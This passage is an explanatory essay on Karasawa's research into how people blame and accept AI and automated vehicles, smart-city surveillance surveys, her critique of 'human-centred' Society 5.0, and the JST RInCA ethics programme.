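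Participants didn't think these occupants had more control over the driving. According to Zhai and colleagues, they expected the occupants to foresee what might happen if they used such a car. This fits Weiner's theory if the relevant choice is the decision to get in, since a passenger who can't stop the car could still have taken the bus. But ordinary taxis also sometimes hit people, so the result suggests that people see relying on a machine as a risk the user takes on, and don't see relying on a human driver that way.

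In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, however, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed users of autonomous vehicles less than human drivers for identical harms, and blamed soldiers who handed their duties to robots less than soldiers who didn't. The less the human was involved in the harm, the more blame went elsewhere. Taken together, the two sets of studies show that people blame the user of a driverless car less than a driver but more than a taxi passenger.

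### When an AI makes an unfair decision

A car crash is obviously bad whoever is blamed for it, but people may not see a moral problem in some other decisions if a machine is responsible. Tanibe cites a survey about real cases, such as software that rated Black prisoners as more likely to reoffend, reducing their chances of parole. Fewer than half of the respondents thought the AI had broken a moral rule. In a separate experiment, participants rated the same immoral acts as slightly less wrong when an AI committed them than when a person did.

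People can also want a machine to follow a different rule from the one they want humans to follow. Bertram Malle and colleagues asked participants about a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Participants thought it worse for a human to divert the trolley, but thought a robot ought to do it. An AI that copied human choices exactly might therefore disappoint the people it was meant to serve.

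Tanibe points out that none of these results settles what the law should be. But he worries that discrimination, which human officials practiced long before AI did, may last longer if people object less when a machine does it. He and Karasawa gave a conference talk in August 2021 on discrimination by AI and whether people perceive it as unfair.

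## Public acceptance of AI and the ethics of new technology

If people object less to discrimination when a machine does it, the machine becomes easier to introduce but no fairer. Researchers can find out whether people accept a technology by surveying their attitudes, but whether people should accept it depends on what it does and to whom. Suppose a town installs cameras that recognise shoplifters, and nine in ten residents are pleased because there is less theft. If the cameras keep mistaking members of a small minority for thieves, the town shouldn't have accepted them, at least in that form.

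Karasawa's group has used surveys to study what makes people willing to use automated vehicles or live in a city that collects data about them. As head of RInCA, she also oversees research on how society should deal with new technology.

### Automated vehicles

Tham, Hashimoto and Karasawa surveyed 840 people about two kinds of automated car for an article that the University of Tokyo lists under 2021. Conditionally automated cars drive themselves but sometimes need a person to take over, while fully automated cars never do. The researchers thought earlier surveys were too simple because they treated all the perceived benefits of automated vehicles as a single quantity, and all the perceived risks as another.

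The answers showed two separate benefits, convenience and less harm, and three separate risks, which concerned physical safety and comfort, cybersecurity, and ease of use. A woman might trust the car not to crash, for example, but worry that a hacker could stop it on the motorway or that her father couldn't work out how to give it an address.

Participants who expected automated vehicles to reduce harm were more willing to use both fully automated cars and cars that need a driver ready to take over. For fully automated cars, participants were also more willing if they expected convenience and less willing if they expected the car to be hard to use. The link with convenience makes sense, because a driver who has to stay ready to take over can't sleep on the way to work. But these expectations may not have caused the willingness, since participants who already wanted such a car may have persuaded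 themselves that it was safe.

The researchers focused on immediate effects and set aside the possibility that automated cars will increase traffic and fuel use by making travel easier. This limits the survey's usefulness for policy, because cars that the public wants might still make congestion worse.

### Smart cities

A smart city runs services such as transport, policing and rubbish collection using data about its residents. The Japanese government promotes such cities as part of Society 5.0, its plan for a "human-centred" society that uses data both to grow the economy and to solve social problems. Hitachi and the University of Tokyo founded a joint laboratory, H-UTokyo Lab, in June 2016 (H-UTokyo Lab, 2023). Karasawa worked with this lab and a counterpart in Kyoto on attitudes to surveillance cameras, health services and automated vehicles. Her students took part alongside company researchers,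 most of them scientists and engineers.

The laboratory defines social acceptance as a community coming to understand what a smart city does, including how it collects personal information, and deciding for itself to accept this. By this definition, residents who don't complain about cameras because nobody told them about them haven't accepted the cameras. In *Subject of Research*, H-UTokyo Lab adds that acceptance depends on each community's character and history, so there is "no universal silver bullet". But it also counts opposition to new technology among the problems that smart cities face, and wants to improve acceptance. Researchers who treat opposition as a problem are more likely to ask how to win opponents over than whether the opponents are right.

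The group's main example of failure was a project in Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned to redevelop part of the waterfront and fill it with sensors. The project ended after strong opposition. In *Social Acceptance of Smart City Projects* (2022), Shimizu, Osaki and colleagues suggest that residents may have feared the company would misuse or leak their data.

*The Social Acceptance of Collecting and Utilizing Personal Information in Smart Cities* (2021), by Shimizu, Osaki and colleagues, including Karasawa, uses a vignette based on the Toronto plan. In it, cameras on streetlights identify everyone who passes so that the city can track criminals and send people information suited to their habits. A company analyses the data and makes money by telling other firms what residents want. It admits that it may sell anonymized data and promises that an internal committee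 will review the decision.

The researchers recruited 568 people across Japan in November 2020 and excluded 143 who failed an attention check, which left 425. Acceptance averaged 3.20 on a scale from one to six, slightly below the midpoint. Trust in the company averaged 3.01, and the perceived likelihood of a leak averaged 3.98.

Acceptance correlated most strongly with trust in the company (.69) and trust in the city (.67), where 1 is a perfect correlation. Its correlation with the perceived likelihood of a leak was weaker (−.33). Participants who thought the city had decided fairly, listened to residents and explained itself tended to trust it more.

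The researchers revised their statistical model twice before it fitted the data well. In the second version, people who saw more risk were significantly less accepting, but this link disappeared in the final version, which added a direct path from trust to acceptance. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not have separated trust from risk. Someone who expects a company to leak her data hardly trusts it. The results therefore don't show that leaks are unimportant when residents trust the city.

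The link between acceptance and personal benefit (.65) is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers measured the two partly with almost the same question. For acceptance, they asked whether the project would be good for the participant, and for benefit, whether it would have a positive impact on them. The group again linked acceptance to trust in the operators and to expected benefits in a separate online experiment with 1,673 people, reported in *What Is Important for Promoting the Social Acceptance of Smart Cities?* (2021).

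For *How Do People View Various Kinds of Smart City Services?* (2021), the group also asked 1,015 people to write about their hopes and fears for one of five services. Average acceptance ranged from 3.59 for a scheme that reports people's offences and unpaid taxes to banks to 3.94 for driverless buses and taxis. People tended to be less accepting of services that collect more personal data. However, the type of service explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, and the services differ in much more than the data they collect.

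The written answers are more useful. Participants worried about surveillance even from sensors at rubbish collection points, perhaps because they thought the sensors would record who threw away what. A city that knows about this worry in advance can explain what the sensors record, or buy sensors that record less.

A mayor can thus learn from a survey, before she signs a contract, that residents doubt the company and want to know more about its plans, but not whether the company deserves their trust. The questionnaire might show the same rise in trust whether she gave residents a real say in the project or paid for a good advertising campaign. She would also learn little from an average about the few people who would bear most of the harm if something went wrong.

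Hitachi and the University of Tokyo jointly funded the study of personal information. The researchers declared no conflict of interest and published their data, so the funding gives little reason to doubt their numbers. But it may help explain why their practical advice is about increasing acceptance, though they recommend consulting residents first and promoting the project's benefits only once people trust those running it.

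### "Human-centred" technology

Karasawa is more critical of Society 5.0 in her own article, *Challenges for the Data-driven Society with a Human-centered Concept* (2020), published in the journal *横幹* (*Oukan*). She objects to the promise that data will satisfy everyone's needs. She argues that people get used to comfort and then want more of it, but resources are limited. If engineers invent a more efficient air conditioner, for example, its owners may simply keep their rooms cooler. In her view, society therefore has to restrain people to some extent, and "human-centred" has to mean that other people are at the centre too.

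She then explains why attempts to restrain people can fail. A man who saves energy because he cares about the environment may come to think he does it for the money once the city pays him, and may stop saving energy if the payments end. People also ask who gains from an attempt to change their behaviour. If they think a company is doing it for profit, they may refuse even though the public would benefit, or do the opposite to prove that they are free. Hiding the attempt could avoid this reaction, but Karasawa warns that it may be unethical to influence people without their knowledge. She recommends testing such measures on a small scale and thinking through how they might fail, because people who expect success are slow to notice problems.

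A project that RInCA funded later offers some support for her doubts about rewards. Shigeto Yonemura, a law professor, studied phone apps that warn users of contact with an infected person. He reported in JST's *ELSI/RRI Information Magazine* (2023) that the prospect of better protection against infection made more people want such an app, but the prospect of a 30% cut in phone bills did not. He concludes that appeals to the good of society work better than appeals to self-interest. But avoiding infection is also in the user's own interest, so his result is stronger evidence that discounts are a poor incentive than it is for his broader conclusion.

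Karasawa also rejects the idea that technology is neutral. Its benefits go mostly to people and places with the money and knowledge to use it, so she wants developers to explain which values it serves and who gains. She argues that public acceptance should rest on that explanation. This is a much better standard than a high survey score, but a well-informed majority could still accept a technology that harms a minority.

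Karasawa recognises that what most people do helps an analyst make predictions but doesn't show what is right. Her example is Beauty.AI, a 2016 online contest in which an AI judged photographs of faces and most of the winners were white. Nobody would criticise a single judge for preferring one white contestant, she writes, but the bias becomes obvious when many such choices add up. Data can also be used to rank people. Someone with a poor early rating online may never get the chance to improve it, because strangers choose whoever is ranked highest.

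Karasawa asks who should be held responsible for harm done by an AI that makes its own decisions: its developer, the AI itself, or the citizens who supply its data and enjoy its benefits. She mentions proposals for society as a whole to pay the victims and give up on retribution. She also describes the opposite approach, from a story in the manga *AIの遺電子* (*AI no Idenshi*), where a self-driving car's AI has something like a personality so that destroying it after an accident can satisfy people's desire to see someone punished. She doesn't choose between these solutions.

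Karasawa ends the article by warning against paternalism. She argues that people should share responsibility for a data-driven society, not just receive whatever its engineers provide. This fits awkwardly with the first half, where most of her advice is for planners who want to change other people's behaviour. She doesn't explain how the public would get a say in which behaviour needs changing.

Karasawa took these ideas to engineers and the public. In January 2021 she lectured on relationships with artefacts in which people play the leading role, and that October she spoke about whether digital technology can become a "just right" tool. At a RInCA event in November 2022, a young editor asked the researchers what would become of COVID-19 in ten years. Karasawa closed the discussion by asking what kind of society the participants wanted to live in. She added that her own generation has to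 question whether what it considers good really is good.

### ELSI, RRI and the RInCA programme

ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social implications (or issues) of science and technology. If tutoring software records every mistake a pupil makes, ELSI researchers might ask who may see the records, what the law allows, and how constant monitoring affects children. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) means considering such effects, and people's values, from the early stages of research, together with the people concerned. Under RRI, teachers and parents would help decide what the tutoring software should do before anyone wrote it.

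Karasawa outlines the history of ELSI and RRI in *中間評価用資料* (2023), her activity report to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). ELSI research first received a substantial budget of its own in the American Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and spent 3–5% of its yearly funds on this research. RRI grew out of this work and developed mainly in Europe. In Japan, she writes, neither had become a normal part of research, and people often raised ethical questions only after a technology was in use.

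JST's Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX) launched RInCA in fiscal 2020 to change this. RInCA funds short feasibility studies, as well as projects that last up to three and a half years and usually receive no more than 12 million yen a year. By fiscal 2022 it had chosen 17 projects and 22 feasibility studies, at a planned direct cost of about 729 million yen. JST's *Program Supervisor* lists 25 projects up to fiscal 2025, on subjects that include flying cars, brain modification and growing food from cells. RInCA had no end date at first, but RISTEX now plans to close it in fiscal 2028.

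Two of the projects are close to Karasawa's own interests. "Autonomy and Affinity in AI Development and Use", led by Makoto Usami of Kyoto University, ran from October 2021 to March 2025 with a planned budget of about 41 million yen. Its Japanese title uses a word closer to "relationships" than to "affinity". When a job-hunter follows an AI's advice, as in the vignette experiment by Tanibe and Karasawa, a question of this kind arises about how far the decision is still her own.

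Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto, leads the other project, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027. It deals with intimate relationships between people and "co-habitant" robots. Karasawa's 2017 experiment suggests one reason to study these relationships. If looking after a robot makes its owner see feelings in it, a manufacturer could exploit that attachment to sell repairs. Karasawa supervises the programme, but Usami, Inatani and their teams are responsible for the research.

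### Steering research without stopping it

In JST's *Message from Program Supervisor*, Karasawa writes that ELSI and RRI research should serve as a "navigator" by asking why people need a technology and what values it is expected to offer. She thinks researchers should neither presume that society will adopt the technology nor use ethics to hold back research.

Asking whether people need a technology is a formality if ethics may never advise against it. Karasawa refuses to presume adoption, which leaves room for the answer that people don't need the technology, and in her 2020 article she accepted that planners shouldn't go ahead with a measure that is too likely to fail. So she probably means that ethics shouldn't obstruct research by default. Tadashi Kobayashi, the director of RISTEX, put the matter more plainly in December 2024, when he asked engineers what they may do, must do and must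 not do, and who should decide.

Some of the projects seem to assume that the technology will be adopted. One aims to develop a method for introducing automated driving. Another's Japanese title refers to the issues that developers must "overcome" to bring flying cars into use. A title is weak evidence of what a team will conclude, but researchers who set out to overcome the obstacles to flying cars are unlikely to conclude that cities don't need them.

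A committee of eight reviewed the programme in JST's mid-term evaluation, *中間評価報告書* (December 2023). The committee praised RInCA's aims, its close management of projects and their links with the places where people develop and use technology. It also approved of a team that Karasawa's programme set up to interview project leaders about the fundamental questions behind their work.

But the committee found RInCA's ultimate goal unclear and wanted a more concrete plan for making ELSI a normal part of research, for example through the rules of JST's other funding programmes. It noted that few people know the terms ELSI, RRI or RInCA, and suspected that only insiders would pick up a magazine called *RInCA*. The projects had not yet produced many findings specific to Japan, although these were supposed to be the programme's distinctive contribution. The committee also considered the grants large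 for the humanities and social sciences, and wanted someone to check whether the teams were using them effectively.

The committee didn't identify any technology that a project had steered onto a different course, which is the most important gap for Karasawa's position. It asked the programme to find ways of measuring its long-term effects on society. Even the earliest full projects were mostly still running, so this doesn't show that her approach fails, but the navigator was still more an ambition than a result. The committee reported no conflicts of interest, but it belongs to RISTEX, so its review is not fully external. JST's project database listed no later evaluation in March 2026.

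The committee also complained that RInCA's overview of its subjects hardly reflected recent developments such as generative AI. None of the five projects that started in fiscal 2024 and 2025 mentions generative AI in its title. Karasawa's message to applicants, which JST has updated since she became an emeritus professor, doesn't mention it either and refers only to information technology in general. She had written in her activity report that she avoided giving priority to particular fields because this might discourage proposals on other subjects. That is sensible for a programme meant to find problems nobody has noticed yet. But RInCA made an exception for COVID-19 in 2020, at the education and science ministry's request, and the spread of generative AI was a good reason to make another.
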